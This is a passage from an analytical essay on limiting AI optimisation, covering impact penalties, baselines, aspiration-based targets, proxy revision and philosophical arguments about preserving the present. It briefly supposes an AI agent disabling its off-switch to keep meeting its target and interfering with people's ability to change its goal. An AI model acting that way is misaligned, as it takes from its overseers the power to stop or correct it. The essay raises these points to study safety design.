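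(1/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

The penalty uses the absolute value of the change, so an action that raises the agent's score on another goal from 10 to 13 incurs the same penalty as one that lowers it to 7. It therefore discourages gaining power as well as destroying things, whereas relative reachability does not penalise an agent for gaining options.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in 2020 in SafeLife, a set of large grid worlds in which patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned points for tasks such as building or removing certain patterns, and its reward did not depend on whether it disturbed the others. With a penalty based on just one randomly generated goal, it still completed its tasks and avoided many of the side effects that an agent without the penalty caused, though its performance was modestly lower.

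A single random goal was enough, which is surprising and suggests that designers may not need to list everything they want to protect. But SafeLife is a simple world, in which most disturbances also make other goals harder or easier for the agent. In the real world, an agent could ruin someone's reputation without much affecting its own ability to do anything. The penalty also treats good and bad changes alike, so a penalty strong enough to stop the agent from causing an epidemic could also stop it from ending one.

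### Impact compared with what?

Every impact measure needs a baseline. The most obvious one, the world as it was when the agent started, works badly because it gives the agent a reason to prevent other people's changes. For example, a robot has to fetch a parcel while a decorator paints the four walls of the kitchen. The robot gets 2 points for the parcel and loses 1 for each wall that no longer looks as it did at the start. If it fetches the parcel, it ends with −2 points if it lets the decorator work and 2 points if it locks the decorator out.

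A better baseline is the world as it would be now if the robot had done nothing since the start. The decorator would have painted the walls anyway, so the new paint doesn't count against the robot. But this baseline creates a different problem, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose the robot's task is to water a dying plant, and it gets its reward as soon as it does. In the baseline the plant is dead, so the living plant counts as an impact. The robot can reduce its penalty by killing the plant once it has the reward.

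Comparing each action with doing nothing *from that moment on* removes this incentive, because once the robot has watered the plant, doing nothing leaves it alive. But this comparison misses delayed effects. If the robot leaves a tap running, the kitchen won't flood until later. By then, doing nothing would let the flood continue, so turning off the tap counts as an impact but the flood doesn't. Designers can make the robot predict each action's later effects when it acts, so that it is penalised for the flood when it opens the tap, but this works only if the robot predicts the flood.

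The first baseline protects the status quo in the sense of the world as it is, and the others protect the course the world would otherwise take. The examples strongly favour the second idea of the status quo, at least for a robot that shares the world with people who have their own plans.

### Aiming at a target

Aspiration-based designs replace maximisation with a target set by the user. The agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal to that target.

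For example, a robot might have two days to gather mushrooms and a target of 8 kg. It can gather up to 10 kg a day, but there is a 25% chance of rain tomorrow, which would lower tomorrow's limit to 4 kg. The robot first works out the lowest and highest expected totals that each action leaves possible. If it gathers 4 kg today, the lowest is 4 kg and the highest is 4 + 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4, or 12.5 kg. The target lies 47% of the way from the lowest to the highest.

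Tomorrow, the robot aims for the same point in whatever range it then has. If it's dry, it gathers 47% of 10 kg, or about 4.7 kg, and if it rains it gathers 47% of 4 kg, or about 1.9 kg. On average that is 4 kg, so the expected total is exactly 8 kg. If no action had a range that included the target, the robot would choose between one that falls short, with an expected total of A, and one that overshoots, with an expected total of B. It would take the second with probability

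p = (target − A)/(B − A)

If the only options were 6 kg and 10 kg, for example, it would choose each half the time. If the robot's model of the world is correct and the target is possible at the start, the expected total is guaranteed to equal the target.

In Yudkowsky's cauldron example, an agent that aims for a 95% chance of a full cauldron gains nothing by going beyond 95%, so this target removes one of the agent's incentives.

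But extreme outcomes can still meet an average target. A heating system with an average target of 20°C could toss a coin each winter and keep the house at either 0°C or 40°C. There are usually many policies that meet a target, and designers want to choose a safe one, which requires some other measure of safety. Simple measures can backfire. A rule that keeps the remaining target away from the limits of what is possible can make the agent do as much as it can at the start. A rule against extreme daily amounts can make it put the work off until only extreme amounts can meet the target.

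An agent with a modest target can still come into conflict with people. If it expects its owner to switch it off before it has finished, it can bring the expected total back up to the target by disabling the switch. The design also assumes that engineers write the decision rule and keep it separate from what the agent learns, but a large language model is a single trained network with no separate decision rule.

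### Fixing the unmentioned features, or revising the goal

The simplest remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider in their model of incomplete goals is to forbid the robot to change any feature that its goal leaves out. If the proxy values the included features exactly as true utility does while the others stay fixed, every gain in proxy utility is an equal gain in true utility.

In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, a planner who must leave beauty alone raises true utility from 6 to 6.58 if the world starts at (3, 3), and from 4 to 6 if it starts at (2, 2). Without this rule, true utility would end at 4.25 in both cases. The rule works well here because the world has unused resources. If the world were already using its whole budget, a planner who could change only happiness would have nothing to gain.

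One objection is that the unmentioned features are often ones nobody can list or measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large, unknown set of features, and Neth makes the same point.

Their other remedy is to let people revise the goal at regular intervals. This isn't enough by itself, because in the worst case the robot destroys a huge amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in its proxy before anyone can react, so the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces a feature missing from the proxy only when it needs the resources for one the proxy includes.

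People then have to choose which features to mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the amount of true utility that one more unit of resources would add if someone spent it on that feature. In symbols, it is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where U is true utility, C is cost and sᵢ is the feature's level. If the goal mentions only the most sensitive features, an efficient robot takes resources from where they do less good and moves them to where they do more. True utility is then sure to rise for a while, and people must revise the goal before the ranking of sensitivities changes. The robot therefore has to change the world slowly enough for them to keep up, and it mustn't interfere with their ability to change its goal.

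Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each stage, the goal includes only the most and least sensitive features, and the robot holds all the others fixed. This process leads to the best feasible state if utility and cost are smooth, returns diminish or stay constant, the marginal cost of a feature doesn't fall as the feature grows, and compactness holds.

The recommendation site from their paper illustrates this. The squares of its four features can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue is 8, engagement and diversity are each 4, and well-being is 2, for a true utility of 18. Well-being is the most sensitive feature and revenue the least, so the first goal includes only these two. The robot moves both to 5.83, which raises true utility to 19.66. Two more rounds, each evening out a pair of features, bring all four to 5 and true utility to its maximum of 20.

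Neth objects that this remedy assumes away the reason for using a proxy. Designers leave well-being out of the goal because they can't measure it, but the first step requires them to include it. They also need to know how sensitive true utility is to every feature. And the result relies on compactness, which he considers too strong a condition.

He does accept the general lesson that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent it from failing. Requiring good results on several proxies at once can also help, but the proxies may all fail to measure the same feature.

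### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", needs much less information. People build the best proxy they can, let the optimiser work, and stop it as soon as true utility starts to fall. They then try to build a better one and begin again. They need to be able to tell whether things are getting better or worse, but they don't need to measure every feature or say how good the world is. Karwowski's stopping rule for trained agents has a similar aim, but it relies on a known limit to the proxy's error instead of people's judgement.

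This doesn't guarantee an improvement, because true utility may fall from the first step. Neth thinks the approach is plausible for public policy, where a government can abandon a target that is doing harm, although laws and institutions may make that difficult. For AI, the approach also requires a system that lets people switch it off. Neth thinks ensuring this is hard but probably easier than finding the ideal proxy for every state of the world.

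The larger problem is noticing the decline in time. In the world of happiness and beauty, suppose the planner has used up the spare resources and reached (3.58, 3), where true utility is 6.58. The planner then raises happiness by 0.1 a year by reducing beauty. If people notice the decline immediately, they keep almost all of the gain. If the effects take four years to become visible, people stop the planner when true utility is about 6.04, barely above the 6 they started with. If the effects take six years, true utility has fallen to about 5.04.

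People also have to work out what caused the decline. Neth points out that a natural disaster or a hostile group could lower true utility while the optimiser is doing good, in which case stopping it would make things worse. Unrelated improvements can also hide damage the optimiser is doing.

### Small steps and unrestrained rivals

All these methods give up some of the benefits of optimisation, since a limit on departures from the present applies to excellent states as well as terrible ones. Taylor suggests reducing this loss by limiting an agent's impact only in a particular domain, but designers then have to know in advance which domain needs protection.

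Limits on single actions can also fail when the actions add up. A quantilizer with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster per decision has about a 63% chance of causing at least one in 10,000 independent decisions, compared with 1% for the base policy. If developers use each quantilizer as the base policy for the next, three rounds with q at 0.01 can make an action a million times as likely as under the original policy, so a one-in-a-million disaster could become certain.

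Impact measures can drift in much the same way. When an agent compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, yesterday's changes become part of today's baseline. If the penalty allows the agent to clear 1% of the remaining forest each day, less than 3% will be left after a year. A fixed baseline would count the total loss, but it brings back the problem of the agent offsetting its effects or interfering with other people.

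Competition makes restraint harder to maintain. A company whose system stays close to ordinary behaviour may lose customers to one whose system doesn't, and may then feel pressure to loosen its limits.

Even if it resists, its system may be little help against an unrestrained rival. If a rival's agent starts turning the countryside into factories, a system whose baseline is what would happen without it treats the factories as normal and any serious attempt to stop them as a large impact. A system whose baseline was the original countryside would try to stop them, but it would also lock out the decorator.

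## What would staying close to the present cost?

What people lose by keeping an optimiser close to the present depends on where the best states are, judged by their own values. The counting argument applies to true utility too. Unless people's values happen to peak close to today's world, their best feasible state is far away, and an optimiser that stays near the present will never reach it.

### The cost of delay

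In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by leaving the rest of the universe unused. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could support 10²³ people at a time. With lifetimes of about a century, each second of delay in settling it loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers built around the stars could run simulated minds, the loss rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

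Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed, even though this looks like an argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years. If their resources could support a steady population for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of the total, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of risk of losing everything. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut that risk by more than one in 100 million.

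Staying close to the present for ever, even in a comfortable world, would fall under Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which covers extinction and any other outcome that permanently and drastically limits what intelligent life from Earth could achieve. So on his argument, a temporary limit on optimisation would lose almost none of that potential, while a permanent one would lose nearly all of it. Many later writers have had the permanent loss in mind. A reference entry, *Astronomical waste*, notes that they often use that phrase for the loss from failed or flawed expansion instead of the loss from delay.

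The argument assumes that each extra happy life adds value, however many there are already, and that future lives count for nearly as much as present ones. Bostrom says that some discounting of the future wouldn't change his view that the waste is enormous. But it would change how much delay matters. At a discount rate of 1% a year, waiting one year loses about as much value as an extra percentage point of risk.

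Delay is also a serious loss if we care only about people who already exist or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today will live to benefit from settling the galaxies, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, by Bostrom's estimate. He compares this to other great tragedies, such as poverty and disease, which might deserve as much attention. But if new technology could greatly extend people's lives, those who die before it arrives would miss almost all of the life they could have had. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to benefit people alive now, compared with one in a billion on the earlier calculation.

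### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates Surviving, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe this century, from Flourishing, the average value of the future if people avoid one. He measures Flourishing as a share of the value of the best feasible future. For illustration, he puts Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, figures close to his own views.

With Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. If Surviving were 99% and Flourishing 1%, the ratio would be 9,801.

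But if Flourishing were 90% and Surviving still 80%, removing the risk would be worth more than twice as much as perfecting the futures that survive. The comparison also leaves out how hard each task is. MacAskill considers this the best argument against giving priority to Flourishing, and isn't confident that Flourishing should come first.

### How a pleasant future could fall short

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, ask how many of the futures people might plausibly reach are close to the best. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, and call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5. They set the values in between by comparison with gambles, so a future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction.

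Many likely futures are mostly great on an easygoing moral view, but on a fussy one very few are, perhaps fewer than 1%, unless people try harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome.

Their test case is "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live in the solar system, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature is flourishing, and animals suffer very little. Most people would probably call this an excellent future, yet it could contain only a small share of the attainable value, for reasons its inhabitants might never notice. If adding happy lives makes the world better, the solar system is a tiny part of the space people could have filled. If only conscious experience matters, resources spent on achievement and friendship might have produced far more bliss. But if achievement and friendship matter in themselves, it would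 be a mistake to fill the universe with blissful machines. People might also own conscious digital beings and treat them badly.

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's simplest model, a future's value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to score anything between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on a fifth has an average score of 0.73 but a value of only 0.03. With five factors, three in four futures are worth less than 0.034, while the best one in a thousand are worth at least 0.48.

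The result depends heavily on the choice to multiply the scores. With five factors, the median future is worth about 2% as much as one that just makes the top thousandth. If value were the average of the scores instead, it would be worth about 58% as much.

Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplying with the example of people whose lives go well in every respect except that they have chronic pain or severe depression. These people's overall wellbeing may be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives. The example works well for a single person, since depression spoils the enjoyment of everything else. It seems weaker for a whole civilisation, where a flaw might affect some groups or places and leave the rest untouched.

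### Bounded and unbounded value

Moorhouse and MacAskill's more general argument starts with views on which value has no upper limit. They concentrate on linear views, on which twice the resources, used equally well, can produce twice the value. People could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

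Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think using all the galaxies would be enough either, because they expect a few uses of resources to be far better than nearly all the others. They cite a preliminary survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about minds that don't exist yet. They add that someone who only suspects that a few uses are vastly better should still expect most of the value to come from those uses.

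An upper limit on value doesn't necessarily make a view easygoing. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a smooth value curve is almost straight, so the view is linear in practice.

The limit could apply instead to humanity's own contribution, and be low enough for people to get close to it. The result then depends on how the view combines good things and bad things. Suppose that x units of either count for x/(x + 1), positively or negatively, and that one unit is what a common-sense utopia around one star contains. If people fill every star system they can reach with good lives, the good things count for nearly 1. If there is also one unit of bad things, and the view scores them separately, they count for −0.5. The total is then just under 0.5, so one star's worth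 of suffering is enough to prevent the whole future from being mostly great.

Subtracting the bad units from the good ones *before* applying the formula gives nearly 1, so this kind of view is easygoing. But it also has strange results. A million galaxies of good things and a million of equally weighty bad things are together worth 0, and adding one happy star raises the value of the whole future to 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill also object that views which limit humanity's contribution can favour one option over another that is more likely to reach any given level of overall goodness.

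Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy. As with utility functions, what counts as "most" depends on how much weight each view gets. Someone who finds the easygoing view much more convincing than its rivals needn't give it up just because they outnumber it. The objections to it are serious, but linear views have a serious problem too. On these views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this can seem fanatical.

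### A gamble on a distant state

How much we would lose by staying close to the present depends heavily on how value grows with the amount of goods, as a simple gamble shows. Suppose the present contains 1 unit of goods, and a powerful optimiser could try to move the world to a distant state with 10¹⁰ units. It would succeed with probability p, and failure would leave the world worthless.

If value is linear, the gamble is better than the present when

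p × 10¹⁰ > 1

so a chance of anything more than one in 10 billion is enough. If the value of x units is x/(x + 1), the present is worth 1/2 and the distant state is worth almost exactly 1. The gamble is then better only when

p × 10¹⁰/(10¹⁰ + 1) > 1/2

which means that success must be very slightly more likely than failure.

The same calculation works for less distant states:

| Units if the attempt succeeds | Chance needed, linear value | Chance needed, value x/(x + 1) |
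|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 50% | over 75% |
| 9 | over 11% | over 56% |
| 10¹⁰ | over one in 10 billion | just over 50% |

With bounded value, most of the possible gain comes early. A world that has reached 9 units has 0.9 of the maximum value, so risking everything for the distant state is justified only if the chance of success is above 90%. With linear value, a chance of less than one in a billion would be enough.

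Someone with a bounded view can still favour a very risky gamble. If value levels off only at around 10¹⁰ units, so that x units are worth x/(x + 10¹⁰), the gamble is worth taking when the chance of success is above two in 10 billion. The chance required also depends on how bad failure would be. If failure produced a world as bad as the distant state is good, even someone with a linear view would need a better than even chance.

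People who aren't sure which view is right have a harder choice. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Elsewhere in the essay they value common-sense utopia at 0.0001 on an unbounded view and at 0.8 on two bounded ones. They value the worst feasible future at −1, except on the view with an upper limit and no lower limit, where it is −10,000. If we treat the near-best future as the best and the dystopia as the worst, the two options are worth:

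| View | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Upper and lower limits | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Upper limit only | 0.77 | about −999 |

A simple average strongly favours caution, at 0.53 against about −333 for the ambitious option. But it gives the gap between extinction and the best feasible future the same weight on all three views, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think the gap should count for more on the unbounded view. One of their alternative scales puts caution only slightly ahead, and another puts the ambitious option far ahead. There is no agreed way to choose between these scales, so uncertainty about values isn't a decisive reason to stay close to the present.

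### Hitting a narrow target

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that people could reach a mostly great future even if only a tiny fraction of futures are mostly great, because people often hit narrow targets when they aim at them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. MacAskill used to think that the future, if people survive, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. Arguments of this kind led him to raise his estimate to nearly 10%, and he later settled on 5% to 10%.

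One weakness of the comparison with flight is that engineers can build a better aeroplane after a crash, but nobody can try out a whole future and start again. Trying harder to reach a good future also means optimising harder, and if value is fragile, aiming at a slightly wrong target could do more damage than not aiming at all.

Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves doubt that nearly everyone will come to share the right aim. People now agree about health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking away from a shared starting point. After 10 metres the walkers are still close together whichever way they went, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. Superhuman advisers could correct people's factual mistakes without bringing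 their values together, and many people might ignore the advice.

Trade between people with different aims is more promising. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a few want as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. The minority would need some resources or bargaining power to begin with, so such a deal might be impossible in a world ruled by a handful of people.

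Trade works less well if both groups have linear values and want the same galaxies for different purposes. Trade also allows extortion. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless those who do care hand over their resources. If bad things matter more than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value.

*Convergence and Compromise* also considers whether people might reach a mostly great future without aiming for one, much as merchants who want to get rich can enrich a whole country. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely if the target is narrow, because self-interest gives people little reason to create good lives for others or to preserve things that are valuable but benefit nobody.

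### Local improvements and distant ideals

People have to choose what kind of society to aim for, and the political philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that they are poor judges of societies very different from their own. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), he described "The Choice" between improving society from where it is and pursuing an ideal that may require making things worse on the way.

Gaus (2018) gave a worked example in a reply to critics of the book. A society has to make decisions about public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each to the market, to a bureaucracy or to a vote, which allows 81 arrangements. At present a bureaucracy handles public goods and the market handles everything else, and the society scores 50 out of 100 for justice. In the ideal, which scores 100, the market handles private goods and people vote on the rest.

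Letting people vote on public goods would bring the society closer to the ideal. But if incomes still depended on the market, the rich might dominate the vote, and justice could fall to 40. Having the bureaucracy set incomes might raise justice to 60, although it moves the society further from the ideal.

Suppose the society can either settle at 60 or try for the ideal, which it rates at 100, and will be stuck at 40 if it fails. Ignoring the time spent on the way, trying is better if the chance of success is above one in three. But the society may be wrong about the ideal. If the ideal would be worth only 75 on average, the chance of success has to be above 57%.

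Gaus thinks such mistakes are likely because institutions interact. Nobody has lived in a society that organises incomes and jobs this way, so predictions about it rely on experience of very different societies. He expects people to revise their view of the ideal drastically as they approach it, and perhaps to find they have already passed it.

Interactions also create local peaks, which are arrangements that no single change can improve. If every institution worked independently, people could reach the ideal by improving each one separately. If interactions were so strong that changing one institution made the score unpredictable, each of the 81 arrangements would have a one in nine chance of beating all eight of its neighbours, so there would be about nine local peaks. With ten areas of decision instead of four, there would be 59,049 arrangements and about 2,800 local peaks.

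Wiens (2017) warns that when a metaphor comes to define a subject, it can keep people from seeing other parts of that subject, and he applies this to Gaus's picture of society as a climber among mountains. Gaus replies that he is using a formal model from biology, in which words like "peak" have exact meanings that don't depend on the metaphor. His reply answers the complaint about vagueness but doesn't settle whether justice behaves like the scores in the model.

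Sacrificing the present for an ideal is a real danger. An essay from the Niskanen Center describes revolutionary socialists who opposed the reforms that led to European social democracy. They knew the reforms would improve workers' lives, and feared that contented workers would no longer want a revolution.

Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026), in *Pursuing social progress*, used simulations to estimate what a society loses by following each strategy. They arranged possible societies on a 33-by-33 grid with up to 19 peaks. "Problem-solvers" moved to the best neighbouring square until none was better than their own. "Ideal-seekers" looked at the three neighbouring squares nearest the ideal and moved to the best of those.

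All the ideal-seekers reached the ideal, compared with 35% of the problem-solvers. The other problem-solvers got stuck on lesser peaks, worth about 73% as much as the ideal on average. However, about 17% of the ideal-seekers' steps made things worse, and they spent about 12% of the journey worse off than when they started. If each step takes a generation, roughly one generation in eight would live in a worse society than the one that began the project. When Hankins and colleagues added obstacles, many ideal-seekers failed to reach the ideal, although they still succeeded more often than problem-solvers.

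These results don't answer Gaus's objection, because the simulated ideal-seekers always know where the ideal is. The 73% figure also depends on how the program sets the heights of the peaks. On a fussy view, one distant peak might be billions of times higher than all the others, and a problem-solver who missed it would achieve almost none of the possible value.

Gaus still leaves room for thinking about ideals. According to the University of Arizona's description of *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, he argues that only a society with diverse moral and political outlooks can hope to understand what an ideal would be like, but that such a society will never devote itself to a single ideal. He defends an open society in which people keep disagreeing.

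### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes as a halfway stage at which society is on track for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. People could pursue this goal without knowing the ideal in advance, just as travellers lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around without knowing where they should end up.

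MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it, and with fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks utopianism has a terrible record, because later generations have found most utopias appalling. Fixing problems one at a time gives no way to set priorities when many huge problems arrive together, which he expects to happen when AI far surpasses human abilities.

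His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and to benefit from trade. People should also be able to reflect on their values, better arguments should tend to win, and a wide range of futures should stay open.

Much of this list would also appeal to someone who wanted to fix today's problems, but the two approaches can conflict. MacAskill's example is whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or to slow it down while people become wiser and better at coordinating. Someone focused on today's problems might favour the faster cures, while someone aiming for viatopia would ask which choice leaves society better able to make later decisions.

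Some of the items also conflict. MacAskill wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn, but any such arrangement closes off some futures. Wealth and technology are useful for almost any purpose, including terrible ones.

Gaus's objection applies here too. People can't know that a society is on track for a near-best future without some idea of where it is heading. MacAskill can reply that it is easier to recognise a good way of making decisions than a perfect society, much as people can judge whether a trial was fair without knowing who committed the crime. That seems right, but *Convergence and Compromise* gives several reasons why people might reflect carefully, with excellent advice, and still not agree on where to go. A viatopia could therefore lead to a future that its inhabitants chose wisely by their own standards but that, by someone else's standards, achieves only a small part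 of what was possible.

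## Is there reason to preserve the present for its own sake?

Someone who expects most distant states to be bad has a reason to keep an optimiser near the present. But people also defend existing things for reasons that have little to do with distant states. They may not know what an arrangement does, be unable to undo a change, or be attached to what the change would destroy. Of these, only attachment is a reason to preserve the present for its own sake, because ignorance and irreversibility are just reasons to be careful with it.

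### Ignorance

The English writer G. K. Chesterton (1929) imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road and wants to remove it because he sees no use for it. A wiser reformer tells him to find out why the fence is there before asking to remove it. Somebody went to the trouble of building it, so it probably had a purpose, even if nobody can now say what it was. Neth uses the same idea to support Actual Balance.

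Chesterton's fence is a reason to investigate before removing something, and it becomes much weaker once a good investigation has found no purpose. Suppose that 30% of the fences that look useless have a hidden purpose, and that removing a useless fence gains 2 units of value while removing one with a purpose loses 20. Someone who removes every fence that looks useless then loses an average of 4.6 units per fence. If they first investigate in a way that would uncover 90% of hidden purposes, and find nothing, the chance of a hidden purpose falls to about 4%, and removing the fence gains about 1.1 units on average.

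It also does little to restrain an agent with the wrong goal. A very capable agent might work out what the fence is for and remove it anyway, because that purpose isn't part of its goal.

Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, extends this kind of respect to the human preference for the status quo, on the grounds that such inborn tendencies probably have some lasting adaptive value. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, set demanding conditions for trusting a human trait because it has survived. Evolution must have had a real chance to find the best level of the trait, the trait must play the same role now as it did then, its drawbacks must not have changed, and what helped people to reproduce must also be what makes their lives go well. The size of the heart relative to the body probably meets these conditions, but a sweet tooth does not, because sugar is no longer scarce.

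Similar questions apply to institutions, whose original purposes may be obsolete or unjust. A fence may have been built to keep in sheep that died a century ago, or to keep poor people off land they used to share.

### Irreversibility

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between developing a natural area and leaving it alone, when development is irreversible and its benefits are uncertain. They showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay development, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open option value or, more strictly, quasi-option value.

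For example, a dam would flood a valley for good. It is equally likely to turn out to be worth +10 or −8, so building it now has an expected value of 1. Waiting a year costs 1 but reveals which it is. The planners can then build the dam if it is worth 10 and leave the valley alone if it isn't, which gives

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4

Building now looks worthwhile, since its expected value is positive, but it gives up 3 units compared with waiting.

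More generally, if the change is good with probability p, its possible loss is L and waiting costs c, waiting beats acting now when

(1 − p) × L > c

Waiting is worthwhile only if the expected loss that people can avoid by learning is greater than the cost of learning. In the example, the avoidable loss is 4 and the cost is 1. If the year's study is less reliable, waiting is worth less. If the study is as likely to be right about a good dam as about a bad one, it must be right more than two thirds of the time to justify the delay.

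If the planners could try the dam for a year and remove it at a total loss of 1 if it turned out badly, building now would be worth 4.5, which is more than waiting. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify delay when people can reverse their mistakes with little loss. Delay can also be irreversible, because the opportunity to build may disappear. If the chance of that happening during the year is more than 60%, the planners should build now.

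Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could have worried about the dangers but couldn't have foreseen literature, humour or most of the other benefits. This is a fair reply to someone who wants never to change, but it leaves out the option of changing later, which Arrow and Fisher's argument supports.

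### Attachment

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a kind of conservatism, a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. We may value something as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to us. He also suggests, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

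*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo had carved it from a unique material and could have destroyed it to make an even more beautiful statue of Eve. On Cohen's view, he would have had a reason to refuse. Something can also have value because of its special relation to its owner. For example, a bride may keep her wedding dress for decades, though she could buy a finer one.

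Pugh and colleagues then change the example so that Michelangelo makes *Eve* from spare material and, moments later, thinks of a better statue that would require destroying it. There now seems to be much less reason to keep *Eve*. They conclude that attachment usually depends more on a shared history than on mere existence. If so, most of the protection goes to things people have lived with for a long time.

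In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) argues that we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even when we could replace them with something as good or better. He concludes that a preference for the status quo can be fully rational when it responds to this reason. He gives the example of the biblical Job, who loses his children and later receives ten more. Even if the new children are just as wonderful, Job has reason to wish that the first ones had lived.

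This reason applies only to valuable things. Nebel also imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without burdening anyone. Many people would see no reason to stay on the left merely because the British drive there now.

### How large a bias?

Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book in which Cohen's essay also appears, puts the bias into a formula. If x is the value of the existing thing and y is the value of its replacement, we should replace it only when

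y − x > Δ(x)

where Δ(x) is the extra weight that the existing thing gets because it exists. If *David* is worth 10 and its extra weight is 3, *Eve* must be worth more than 13. Cohen accepted that this makes conservatism "an expensive taste", because people who hold it give up some value in order to keep valuable things. He declined to say how much weight it should have against other principles, as Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, notes, though Pugh and colleagues report that he thought justice always took precedence over it.

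Bader points out that the preference can reverse after the change. Suppose *Eve* is worth 12. Beforehand, replacing *David* with *Eve* would mean losing 13 to gain 12. But once *Eve* exists, it also gets the extra 3, so it counts for 15 and we should be glad of the change.

The bias can also lock in a mistake. Suppose a third statue would be worth 14. It would be good enough to replace *David*, but not good enough to replace *Eve* if Michelangelo had already wrongly replaced *David* with *Eve*. Similarly, if an optimiser turned the present world into a mediocre one that contained valuable things, the new world's inhabitants would have reason to preserve those things.

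Nebel replies to the charge of inconsistency by treating the status quo as a reference point. Someone can prefer *David* while *David* exists and *Eve* while *Eve* exists, without ever holding both preferences at once. Unlike the person who kept paying to exchange tea, coffee and cocoa, they cannot be exploited with a circle of swaps. Every swap they accept brings something at least 3 units better in itself, so no series of swaps can lead back to the start.

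Existing bad things cause more trouble for Cohen's view. If they count as worse because they exist, a thing worth −10 counts as −13, and replacing it with something worth −12 looks like an improvement. The new thing then counts as −15, so a replacement worth −14 looks attractive. After ten such replacements, the value has fallen to −30. To avoid this, Cohen would have to limit the bias to good things, and Bader complains that Cohen doesn't explain why it should be limited. Bader thinks it would be more promising to say that existing things have a status people should respect than to give them extra value.

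### The reversal test

People often favour the status quo for no good reason. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2% preferred their present combination and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable one that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% preferred what they had and only 5.8% chose the more reliable supply.

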